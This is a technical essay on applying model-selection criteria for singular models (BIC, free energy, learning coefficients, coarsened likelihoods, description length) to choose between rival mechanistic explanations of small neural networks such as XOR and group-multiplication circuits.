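# Choosing between rival mechanistic explanations of a neural network with model selection for singular models

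## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Model selection is the part of statistics that deals with choosing between models of the same data. It becomes relevant to interpretability when researchers have two explanations of how a network works that both fit everything measured so far, and want a better reason than taste to prefer one.

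Two rival explanations can fit even a very small network. The exclusive-or function (XOR) takes two bits and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One recipe computes "at least one bit is 1" and "both bits are 1", and returns 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "only the first bit is 1" and "only the second bit is 1", and returns 1 if either is true. The recipes agree on all four possible inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched its activations for two candidate recipes of this kind. They found perfect implementations of both in the same network.

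Researchers have also run into this without looking for it. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied small networks that had learned to combine two elements of a mathematical group. For instance, given two reshufflings of five objects, a network would output the single reshuffling that results from doing one after the other. They concluded that the network turns each reshuffling into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and concluded instead that the units sort reshufflings into classes called cosets (all those that put object 4 in first place, for example) and that the network works out the answer from class membership. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits their account just as well. For example, the network's outputs correlate with a quantity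 from the matrix account, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets would also produce that correlation.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later found structure that both teams had overlooked and proposed an explanation that includes parts of both earlier ones. So it may be that neither earlier explanation is entirely right, and any statistical method for choosing between them has to allow for that possibility.

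### Circuits, explanations and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. The components can be single units or larger parts, such as the attention heads that move information between words in a language model. A circuit only specifies where the behaviour is produced, while a mechanistic explanation also specifies which algorithm those parts run. Rivals are mechanistic explanations of the same behaviour of the same network that cannot all be right. They may propose different algorithms, as with XOR, or place the same algorithm in different parts.

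An intervention replaces an internal activation with another value to see how the output changes. In the common version, the interchange intervention, the new value comes from running the network on a second input. Suppose two explanations of an XOR network predict the same output on every ordinary input, but the first says a certain hidden unit carries "both are on" and the second says it carries "only the first is on". An interchange intervention could run the network on (1, 1) but overwrite this unit with its activation on (0, 0). Under the first explanation, "both are on" changes from true to false while "at least one is on" stays true, so the output should change from 0 to 1. Under the second, "only the first is on" is false for both inputs, so the output should stay 0.

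Ordinary inputs and outputs can be useless for choosing between rival mechanistic explanations, however many one collects. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that transferred the answer from one run to another in more than 90% of interchange interventions. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

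*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits can be functionally interchangeable, so interventions do not always rule out all but one explanation either. Real circuits also reproduce behaviour only approximately, typically explaining 60–80% of behavioural variance according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Choosing between rivals therefore usually means choosing between imperfect fits, and it is a well-known problem in statistics that the candidate with more parts tends to fit a little better simply because it has more parts.

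### Likelihood, and why averaging penalises flexibility

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. The likelihood of a setting is the probability the model gives the observed data at that setting. Because likelihoods of large data sets are tiny, people work with their logarithms. Natural logarithms give log-likelihoods in units called nats. If one setting's log-likelihood is one nat higher than another's, the data are about 2.7 times as probable under the first setting.

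Suppose a coin is tossed ten times and lands heads six times, and we compare two models of it. The first model has a fair coin and no parameters, so it gives this particular sequence a probability of 1/1024, or 0.00098. The second has one parameter, the coin's chance of heads. At the best setting, 0.6, the likelihood is 0.00119. The second model fits better, and its best fit can't be worse than the first model's because it includes the fair coin as a special case.

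The marginal likelihood removes this built-in advantage. It is the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over its parameters under the prior, which is a distribution stating how plausible each setting was before the data came in:

$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M)\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $M$ the model, $\theta$ its parameters and $\varphi$ the prior. If every chance of heads is equally plausible beforehand, the average for the second, more flexible model is 1/2310, or 0.00043, less than half the fair coin's figure. Most settings of the flexible model fit six heads in ten badly, which lowers its average. Equivalently, a model's probabilities over all possible data sets must sum to one, and a flexible model spreads that total thinly. The flexible model can still win despite this penalty. With nine heads in ten, its average is 1/110, far above the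 fair coin's.

The result depends on the prior. Someone who had put all the prior weight on 0.6 would have got 0.00119 and reached the opposite conclusion. This dependence is a real weakness with circuits, because nobody has an obvious prior over the strength of a connection.

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, and lower is better. For six heads in ten tosses, it is 6.93 nats for the fair coin and 7.75 nats for the flexible model.

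### Two criteria with two aims

The integral is rarely easy, so Gideon Schwarz proposed a shortcut in 1978, the Bayesian information criterion. In the form that Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, use, it reads

$$\mathrm{BIC} = \log p(D \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{d}{2}\log n$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting setting, $d$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations. Higher is better. The penalty comes from the shape of the likelihood. With plenty of data, only settings close to the best one contribute to the average, and around that point the log-likelihood looks like an upside-down bowl. The bowl narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each direction. With $d$ directions, the share of parameter space that still fits shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$, and the logarithm of that is the penalty. For the flexible coin model BIC gives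 −7.88, against an exact value of −7.75.

Akaike's information criterion, AIC, is older and has a simpler penalty:

$$\mathrm{AIC} = \log p(D \mid \hat\theta) - d$$

Many textbooks multiply both formulas by −2, so that lower is better. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) explains the $d$ as a correction for how much fitting $d$ parameters improves the apparent predictions by chance alone.

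AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data, while BIC approximates the marginal likelihood. Under suitable conditions BIC is consistent, meaning that the probability of selecting the smallest true model tends to one as the data grow. With eight or more observations, BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does (3.5 nats against 1 at a thousand observations), so a complicated model can predict well and still score badly on BIC.

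If we use BIC to identify the algorithm a network runs, we assume that one of the candidate explanations is true. Statisticians call a set of models misspecified when none of them contains the process that produced the data, and the group-multiplication dispute suggests that sets of circuit explanations will often be misspecified. Gelman and colleagues do not usually find it useful to think about the probabilities of models at all. Prediction is a more modest aim when choosing between rival circuits, and it still makes sense when every candidate is wrong.

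### Where counting parameters fails

The derivation of BIC needs the bowl. Whether there is one depends on the Fisher information matrix,

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p(x \mid \theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x \mid \theta)^{\top}\right]$$

which measures how sharply the model's distribution changes as the parameters move away from $\theta$. If the matrix is invertible, a small step in any direction changes the distribution. If it is not, there is some direction in which a small step has no first-order effect. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives the standard definition: a model is regular if no two parameter settings produce the same distribution and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite (hence invertible) everywhere. Every other model is singular.

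Mixture models are the classic singular case. In a mixture, each observation comes from one of several hidden groups, or components, as when a sample of fish lengths combines two species that nobody recorded. The analyst wants to know how many components there are. Take two bell curves of known width with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the first holding a share $\alpha$ of the observations, and fit them to data that really come from a single bell curve centred on zero. The truth now has many descriptions:

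- both means are zero, and $\alpha$ can be anything
- $\alpha$ is 1 and $\mu_1$ is zero, and $\mu_2$ can be anything, because the second component is empty
- $\alpha$ is 0 and $\mu_2$ is zero, and $\mu_1$ can be anything

In place of a bowl with one lowest point there are intersecting valleys with flat floors. (Swapping the names of the two components also gives the same distribution, but that only makes a second copy of the bowl and does no harm to the penalty.)

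Drton and Plummer measured the effect by simulation. They drew 200 data sets at each of several sizes from 50 to 100 observations, computed the marginal likelihood of the two-component model and plotted twice its logarithm, relative to the likelihood under the true distribution, against $\log n$. With three parameters, BIC implies a slope of −3. The slope was −2.98 on data from two well-separated components but −1.62 on data from a single bell curve, close to the −1.5 that the theory of singular models gives. At 100 observations, BIC subtracts 6.9 nats for the three parameters, while the theoretical figure for one-component data is about 3.5. The learning coefficient, which is the correct multiplier of $\log n$, therefore depends on the true distribution, which the analyst is trying to find.

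The factor model has a similar problem. It treats many measured quantities, such as scores on a dozen school tests, as weighted sums of a few unobserved factors plus noise, and the statistician must decide how many factors there are. Rotating the factors and counter-rotating the weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so statisticians count only the parameter dimensions that affect predictions. But no fixed correction can account for a surplus factor, because the extra redundancy appears only when the data have fewer factors than the model.

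Neural networks have all these redundancies at once. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, compare logistic regression, which passes $\alpha + \beta x$ through an S-shaped curve $\sigma$, with a network of one hidden unit:

$$f(x) = \gamma + \delta\,\sigma(\alpha + \beta x)$$

The logistic model's Fisher information matrix is invertible as long as the input varies. The network's matrix is not invertible when $\delta$ is zero, because the unit is then disconnected from the output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can take any value without affecting it. The parameters of an empty mixture component are unconstrained in the same way.

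Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue many more symmetries. Two hidden units in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the output. Where one weight matrix directly follows another, only the product $W_2 W_1$ affects the output, so the pair can be replaced by $W_2 g^{-1}$ and $g W_1$ for any invertible matrix $g$. A 5×2 matrix and a 2×3 matrix have 16 entries between them, but the set of their possible products has only 12 dimensions. The query and key matrices, which determine where an attention head attends, have the same freedom. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, a 2020 paper, states the general result that many-layered networks are strictly singular.

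### From counting components to choosing circuits

Deciding whether a third attention head, or an extra intermediate step in the algorithm, belongs in the explanation of a network is like deciding whether a third component in a mixture model is real or only fits noise. In both cases, the larger candidate fits at least as well, but if the addition does nothing, some of the candidate's parameters are redundant and BIC penalizes it too heavily.

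The analogy is also imperfect. A three-component mixture contains the two-component one as a special case, but neither the matrix account nor the coset account of group multiplication contains the other. A mixture is already a probability model, while a circuit diagram assigns no probabilities. Finally, the network's weights are parameters of a model of the training data, whereas an explanation's parameters belong to a model of how the network responds to interventions. The two models can differ in how redundant their parameters are, so low complexity in one does not imply low complexity in the other.

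These gaps determine the order of work. The analyst first writes each rival as a model that assigns probabilities to the network's outputs, including its outputs under intervention. The analyst then looks for tests on which the rivals disagree, because when two rivals assign the same probabilities to the data, the only basis for preferring one is that it is simpler. The next step is to measure each model's complexity, taking its redundancies into account, and compute the scores. Finally, the analyst checks whether the preferred explanation predicts interventions that were not used in the scoring, whether it is still preferred under a different prior, and whether any of the rivals fits well enough to be worth choosing.

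## Writing rival explanations as models that can be scored

Méloux and colleagues define a mechanistic explanation as a circuit paired with a mapping from the activations of the circuit's units to the values of an algorithm's variables. For an XOR network, the mapping might set "both bits are 1" to true whenever a certain unit's activation exceeds 0.7. Neither the circuit nor the mapping specifies a probability, so criteria based on likelihoods cannot score the explanation yet. Bayesian model choice, as Drton and Plummer describe it, needs a finite set of candidate models, a prior probability for each, a prior over the parameters within each, and a likelihood. Anyone comparing circuit explanations this way has to supply all of these and also decide what the data are, which a statistician can usually take as given.

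### What counts as one observation

The simplest observation is one input and the network's output. But rival explanations can agree on every output of the unmodified network, so the observations should also include interventions. Each intervention consists of a base input, a second input, the units to overwrite and the resulting output.

Every rival explanation also has to predict the same observations, because likelihoods from different data sets are not comparable. Interchange accuracy, the share of interchange interventions whose outcome an explanation predicts correctly, usually doesn't meet this requirement. It covers only interventions on the units where that explanation places a variable, so rivals that use different units are tested on different data. It is fairer to test every rival on one pool of interventions that covers all the units any rival uses. If an explanation gives a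 unit no role, it predicts that intervening on that unit has no effect.

The observation also includes the replacement value. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, edited a published circuit that completes a range of years with a later year, then compared pairs of equal-sized versions. Their score was higher for the worse circuit, meaning the one that gave a later year less often, in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from another prompt and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

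Interventions also affect more than their target. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when someone removes an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. An explanation that leaves out this compensation will mispredict the effect of removing the head, even if it describes the head correctly.

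Finally, observations should be roughly independent. Geng and colleagues ran each prompt with three sources of replacement activations, but averaged the results within each prompt before averaging across prompts. Counting a prompt's three runs as three observations would overstate the evidence.

### From predictions to probabilities

A Boolean algorithm predicts 0 or 1 outright. Taken literally, it gives the whole data set a probability of zero after a single miss. The simplest repair is an error rate $\varepsilon$: the explanation gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to the output it predicts and $\varepsilon$ to the other. With $k$ misses in $n$ trials, the log-likelihood is

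$$(n-k)\log(1-\varepsilon) + k\log\varepsilon$$

and the best-fitting $\varepsilon$ is $k/n$. This turns accuracy into nats. An explanation that is right on 95% of interventions scores −0.199 nats per trial, and one that is right on 90% scores −0.325. Over 1,000 trials, the gap is 127 nats.

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so the comparison has to be between distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

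$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_y p_M(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_M$ is the network's distribution on input $x$ and $p_S$ the explanation's. If we draw one token from the network at each input, this is the average number of nats by which the explanation's log-probability falls short of the network's own. A difference in average KL between two rivals is therefore an expected difference in log-likelihood per input. But drawing one token is only a convention. Drawing ten per input would multiply the likelihood term by ten without running the network on anything new.

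KL is a sensible default for language models because it measures behaviour and is already in nats, but it doesn't reliably identify the circuit that behaves best. Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by four automated search methods on four language-model tasks. Among pairs of equal size, the circuit with the lower KL did worse on fresh prompts in 13.2–24.4% of cases, depending on the method. A penalty on circuit size can't correct these cases, because the sizes are equal. Some such cases are expected, since a tiny shift in probabilities can change the top answer. But restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent cases chosen by the researchers, so the artificial setting in which the circuit runs contributes to the problem.

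Some explanations predict numbers, such as the value of an activation. The standard choice is then to treat the discrepancy as Gaussian noise of unknown variance, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, do for formulas fitted to measurements. If $s^2$ is the mean squared error, the best log-likelihood is

$$-\frac{n}{2}\left[\log(2\pi s^2) + 1\right]$$

so cutting the squared error by 10% is worth about 0.053 nats per observation. The trouble is that a network with fixed weights normally has no noise. The errors are systematic, and errors in the 768 coordinates of an activation in GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) are unlikely to be independent, so adding up their log-likelihoods can greatly exaggerate the evidence. An error in a direction that later layers ignore also costs as much as one in a direction they use. And as an explanation becomes exact, $s^2$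 goes to zero and the score grows without limit.

Researchers can also avoid probabilities by setting an error tolerance and choosing the simplest explanation that stays within it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) takes a related pass-or-fail approach. It tests whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing the circuit destroys the ability, and whether the circuit contains redundant connections. Such tests can't rank two rivals that both pass or both fail.

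### What is free, and what it costs

The network's weights stay fixed. The free parameters are the quantities an investigator adjusts to make the explanation fit: thresholds in the mapping, the direction or subspace of activation space that is supposed to represent a variable, the gains (how strongly one variable affects the next), and the error rate. Each needs a prior, and the marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over these priors.

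Discrete choices cost something as well. Placing a variable in one of 144 attention heads costs $\log 144$, or 5.0 nats, if every head was equally plausible beforehand. Choosing a pair of heads costs 9.2. If someone tries all 144 heads and reports the best one without this charge, the explanation looks better than it is. (Rivals that choose equally often from the same list pay the same, and the charge cancels.)

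Explanations that use subspaces can incur much larger penalties. Specifying a single direction in a 768-dimensional activation space takes 767 numbers. With 10,000 observations, the BIC penalty for those numbers is 3,532 nats, which would rule out almost any explanation that located its variable by searching over directions. However, the outputs may barely depend on most of the 767 numbers, and the learning coefficient is meant to account for that.

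The prior over algorithms also needs to be chosen carefully. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note that treating all formulas as equally plausible amounts to expecting a complicated one, because complicated formulas exponentially outnumber simple ones. They base their prior on how often each mathematical operation appears in a collection of published formulas. Interpretability researchers have no comparable collection of confirmed network algorithms, so any prior here is partly a guess, and it makes sense to try more than one.

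The set of rivals should include at least two baselines. One is the full network as an explanation of itself, which fits perfectly but is extremely complex. Another is a lookup table of inputs and outputs, which explains nothing about how the network generalizes. If neither of the candidates of interest scores better than these baselines, it is too early to choose between them.

### Nested and non-nested rivals

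Two rival explanations are nested if fixing some parameters of the larger one gives the smaller one. Suppose a single internal variable drives the output in one explanation, and the other adds a second variable with its own gain. When that gain is zero, the second variable has no effect, so the direction that supposedly carries it can be anything. As with the empty mixture component, some parameters then have no effect on the output. Here there are up to 767 of them, so BIC can penalize the larger explanation by thousands of nats too much.

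sBIC was built for nested families like this. But it needs the learning coefficients in advance, which, as Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, object, limits the problems it can handle. For circuit explanations somebody would first have to derive them. WBIC, which estimates the free energy by sampling, doesn't need them.

The matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication are non-nested, meaning neither is a special case of the other. The standard chi-squared likelihood-ratio test assumes nesting, so it does not apply. sBIC helps little here, because its corrections come from smaller models nested in larger ones. We can still compare the accounts' free energies, which are defined for any two models of the same observations, or their predictive scores, such as WAIC. Plain BIC is defensible only if each model is regular around its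 own best fit.

Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements, resembles this second problem because often neither of two competing formulas is a special case of the other. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo score each formula by BIC plus the prior. In one test, they generated data from a straight line, with 10 to 1,000 points and four levels of noise, and their method generally recovered the line. It chose too simple a formula only where the noise was so heavy that the difference hardly affected predictions. This result is encouraging, but the candidates included the true formula, which is rarely the case in circuit research.

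### More inputs can reverse the verdict

An investigator with a trained network can run almost as many inputs as they like, whereas a medical statistician with 200 patients is limited to $n = 200$. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, so a network that combines two reorderings has 14,400 possible inputs. Interchange interventions pair one input with another, which gives about 207 million observations for each choice of units to overwrite. For a language model, the number of possible observations has no practical limit.

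This would be welcome if one of the explanations were exactly right. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, show what happens when none is. Misfit enters the log marginal likelihood multiplied by $n$, while the complexity penalty grows only with $\log n$. Suppose a simple explanation fits worse than a complex one by $\delta$ nats per input, and the complex one's learning coefficient is larger by $\Delta\lambda$. Ignoring terms that stay bounded, the free energies differ by

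$$F_{\text{simple}} - F_{\text{complex}} \approx n\,\delta - \Delta\lambda \log n$$

and the complex explanation wins when this is positive. Take $\delta = 0.001$ and $\Delta\lambda = 10$. A misfit of 0.001 nats means that the simple explanation gives the network's outputs probabilities about 0.1% lower on average.

| Inputs | Extra misfit of the simple explanation (nats) | Extra penalty on the complex one (nats) | Winner |
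|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69 | simple, by 68 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | simple, by 82 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | simple, by 15 |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | level |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | complex, by 862 |

With these figures, the favoured explanation changes from the simple one to the complex one at about 117,000 inputs. Running the reshuffling network on every ordinary input would favour the simple explanation, but adding enough interventions would favour the complex one, even if the misfit per observation stayed the same. With a larger gap in fit of 0.1 nats, the change would come at about 650 inputs.

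The criterion is correct to select the complex explanation. That explanation is closer to the network, and enough data will make this certain. But the data can't determine whether a discrepancy of 0.001 nats is large enough to matter.

Statisticians have worried about this since at least 1938, when Joseph Berkson remarked that with some 200,000 observations a standard test would reject the normal distribution for any real measurements. In *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, Lindsay and Liu (2009) tested the heights of 2,603 women for normality. The heights passed when recorded to a tenth of a centimetre, but the test decisively rejected normality when Lindsay and Liu rounded them to whole centimetres. Similarly, when a mixture model doesn't match the data exactly, it acquires spurious components as the data accumulate.

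### Deciding how much misfit to forgive

The most direct remedy is to state beforehand how much misfit doesn't matter. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed doing this in 1954 by replacing the hypothesis that a model is true with the hypothesis that the truth lies within a certain distance of it. They didn't explain in detail how to choose the distance. Interpretability researchers haven't agreed on one either, and the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or minimal.

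Lindsay and Liu's model credibility index is the sample size at which a test would reject the model half the time. For the blood pressures of 1,239 women, a normal distribution had an index of 315 under one common test, so samples of 100 look normal. The index depends on the model, the test and the source of the data, but not on how much data was collected. Similarly, reporting the crossover at 117,000 inputs is more informative than naming the winner at one arbitrary $n$.

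Miller and Dunson build the tolerance into the likelihood. Ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. Their coarsened version conditions only on its having produced data within some distance $R$ of what was observed. Since nobody knows $R$, they give it an exponential prior with mean $1/\alpha$. When the distance is relative entropy (another name for KL divergence), the result is approximately the ordinary calculation with the likelihood raised to a power:

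$$p(D \mid \theta)^{\zeta_n}, \qquad \zeta_n = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

The effective number of observations is $n\zeta_n$, which is close to $n$ for small samples and never exceeds $\alpha$. The coin example uses $\alpha = 1250$ to tolerate shifts of about 0.02 in the chance of heads. When the coin landed heads 51% of the time, the standard method eventually rejected the hypothesis that it was fair, but the coarsened method did not. At 56%, both methods rejected it.

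For the two explanations above, $\alpha = 1000$ would cap the effective sample at 1,000 inputs, and the simple explanation would win however many inputs the investigator ran. This $\alpha$ corresponds to an expected discrepancy of 0.001 nats, but the complex explanation would have to fit better by 0.069 nats per input to win, because it has to overcome a penalty of 69 nats with only 1,000 effective inputs. Lowering that threshold to 0.001 nats would require an $\alpha$ of about 117,000. It therefore helps to work out the threshold that a chosen $\alpha$ implies for the rivals being compared, and to try other values. Miller and Dunson varied $\alpha$ for a time series whose true model used the previous four steps, plus a small disturbance that their candidates could not represent. With 10,000 observations, any $\alpha$ between 100 and 1,200 put most of the probability on four steps.

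Relative entropy suits explanations that are slightly wrong everywhere. For explanations that are right on nearly every input but badly wrong on a few, total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event) may work better, because a small share of inputs can change it only a little. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) shows how to approximately maximize a coarsened likelihood based on this distance by giving the observations different weights.

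The last option is to plot misfit against complexity for every rival explanation and publish the whole curve. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, discusses such a curve for proofs about a small transformer. Checking every input gives the tightest guarantee of accuracy but the longest proof, while the claim that accuracy is at least 0% needs almost no proof. Between these extremes, proofs that exploit the network's structure give tighter guarantees for their length.

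Guimerà and Sales-Pardo dislike the usual next step of picking the "elbow" of the curve by eye. Minimizing the free energy selects a point by a fixed rule. At $n$ inputs, adding one unit of learning coefficient is justified only if it reduces misfit by more than $(\log n)/n$ nats per input. That threshold is 0.0069 at 1,000 inputs and 0.0001 at 117,000. Choosing $n$ or $\alpha$ therefore sets how much misfit must fall to justify added complexity. With the curve, readers can make that choice themselves and still see which rivals are worse on both misfit and complexity.

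### The same score as a description length

Equivalently, explanations can be compared by message length. An efficient code uses $-\log p$ nats for an event of probability $p$ (one nat is 1.44 bits), so a model's free energy is the length of the message needed to send the data with a code built from that model. Specifying which model was used adds minus the log of its prior probability, and the best explanation has the shortest total message. For a circuit explanation, sender and receiver both have the inputs and the list of interventions, and the message conveys the outputs.

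Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extend this to singular models. The sender first states a parameter setting to limited precision, then sends the data using it. The best precision gets finer as $1/n$. Naming a setting costs minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space that gives nearly the same distribution, and that share shrinks roughly like $n^{-\lambda}$. In a flat valley many settings will do, so the sender needs fewer digits. The excess length over an ideal code is

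$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

plus a bounded term, where $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. The proof assumes that the model contains the true distribution. For circuit explanations, the misfit comes on top.

ARC applies the idea to explanations, under the name surprise accounting. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Without an explanation, this result carries 256 bits of surprise. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes one bit and makes TRUE more likely, which reduces the total of explanation and remaining surprise to 107.25 bits. Adding a pattern in the NOT gates takes 15 more bits but removes slightly more surprise than that, so the total falls to 107.17. Noting that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half brings the total down to 23 bits, with no surprise remaining.

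The near tie at 107 bits depends on using 15 bits to encode the pattern of NOT gates, one bit for each pair of corresponding inputs in the two halves. This encoding assumes that a NOT gate was as likely to be present as absent at each input. A different assumption could reverse the order of the two nearly tied explanations, but the full explanation would still have the best score by a wide margin.

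*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses description length to judge sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For one layer of GPT-2, sending the activation directly at seven bits per number takes 5,376 bits per token. A typical autoencoder, with 65 active features out of 25,000, takes 1,405, although it loses some detail. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation takes 13,993. The paper leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary because its size is fixed while the data grow. At the same precision, the typical dictionary would take about 134 million bits. The autoencoder would save that many after about 34,000 tokens, so here too, which description is shorter depends on $n$.

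Their framework can also choose between two dictionaries that fit equally well. Suppose features A and B are each present half the time, independently. One dictionary contains A and B. The other contains "A alone", "B alone" and "both". The second has fewer active features on average (0.75 compared with 1), so a sparsity criterion selects it. But it needs 2.43 bits per activation, compared with 2 for the first, so their framework selects the first. If A and B always occurred together, the second would need 1 bit and their framework would select it instead.

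*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to mechanisms by splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original. It trains the components so that each is simple and only a few are needed on any input. On three toy models, the method found the known mechanisms with small errors. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a similar method to a language model, and requires the components to preserve behaviour even when an adversary chooses which supposedly unneeded ones to remove. Minimum description length motivates the 2025 method, but its training adds up separate losses for fit, number of components and simplicity. The total is not a message length and can't be read as a free energy.

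Description length is also used in training, which is easy to confuse with scoring explanations. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) select networks by the bits needed to write down the network plus the bits needed for its training data. This favours simple networks but does not choose between two explanations of an existing network. Their argument for counting bits instead of limiting the size of weights also applies to scoring explanations. A single weight with enough digits could store an entire data set, and a flexible enough mapping from activations to variables can hide the answer in the same way.

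## Finding tests on which the rivals disagree

When two rivals give the same probabilities to all the data collected so far, only the penalty and the prior can separate them. Suppose both fit 1,000 observations equally well at their best settings, and the second has a learning coefficient larger by 2. Ignoring bounded terms, its free energy is higher by 2 log 1000, or 13.8 nats. With equal prior probabilities, the odds favor the first by a million to one, even though the second fits every observation just as well at its best setting. Another 1,000 tests of the same kind would raise the odds to four million to one.

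A few tests on which the rivals disagree can overturn this. Suppose they predict opposite outputs for some intervention, and each allows for a 5% error rate. The explanation that matches the outcome gave it 19 times the probability that the other did, a gain of 2.94 nats. Errors sometimes favor the wrong explanation, so the correct one gains 2.65 nats per test on average, and six such tests are enough on average to outweigh the 13.8 nats. In general, the expected gain from a test is the KL divergence of the rival's prediction from the correct explanation's, which is zero wherever they agree. A researcher can calculate it from the explanations alone, and so can compare many possible interventions before running any of them on the network.

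### Scoring an explanation by interchange interventions

Interchange interventions are the usual source of such tests. Méloux and colleagues give a formal definition of the score, which works as follows for one variable of a proposed algorithm:

1. Carry out an interchange intervention on the units that supposedly carry the variable, and note the network's output.
2. Do the same with the algorithm: work out the variable's value on the second input, then run the algorithm on the base input with that value in place.
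3. Count a match if the two outputs are equal.

The interchange accuracy is the share of matches over all pairs of a base input $b$ and a second input $s$. With $N$ possible inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbb{1}\left[\,y_{\text{algorithm}}(b,s) = y_{\text{network}}(b,s)\,\right]$$

XOR has four inputs and therefore 16 ordered pairs of inputs. According to the two explanations given earlier, a single hidden unit carries either "both are on" or "only the first is on". The table gives the output each explanation predicts, with the first explanation's prediction before the slash.

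| Base input | Second input (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The two explanations disagree on six of the 16 pairs, so if the first is exactly right, the second still scores 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. Four of those matches are guaranteed, because overwriting a unit with its own value changes nothing. A middling interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence. Researchers who can't run every pair usually draw pairs at random, but picking pairs on which the rivals disagree is better because many random pairs will be uninformative.

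### Counting every explanation of a small network

The XOR network with two hidden layers of three units is small enough to search exhaustively, and Méloux and colleagues did so in two directions. One search started from circuits. They deleted units and connections in every possible combination, ran each remaining network on its own, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they went through the units layer by layer and listed every logic gate that a threshold on the unit's activation could represent. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

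The other search started from the two candidate algorithms and tried every way of assigning their variables to groups of units. It found 159 mappings that had perfect interchange accuracy and were not contained in any broader mapping.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. For networks with two units in each hidden layer, the first search found a median of 38 explanations and the second found a median of 8. With five units, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700, even though the first search considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

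When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, then stopped changing significantly. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. A language model's explanations may therefore not be closer to unique, even though it does far more than four things.

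These counts overstate the problem, because not all of the explanations are rivals. For one XOR network, the paper's appendix lists all twelve mappings that the second search found, which are spread over four formulas. All twelve place "both bits are 1", or its negation, in the same unit, and "at least one bit is 1", or its negation, in one or both of that layer's other two units. Two of the formulas are the same recipe with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. No test can separate those two, and none is needed, since both can be right.

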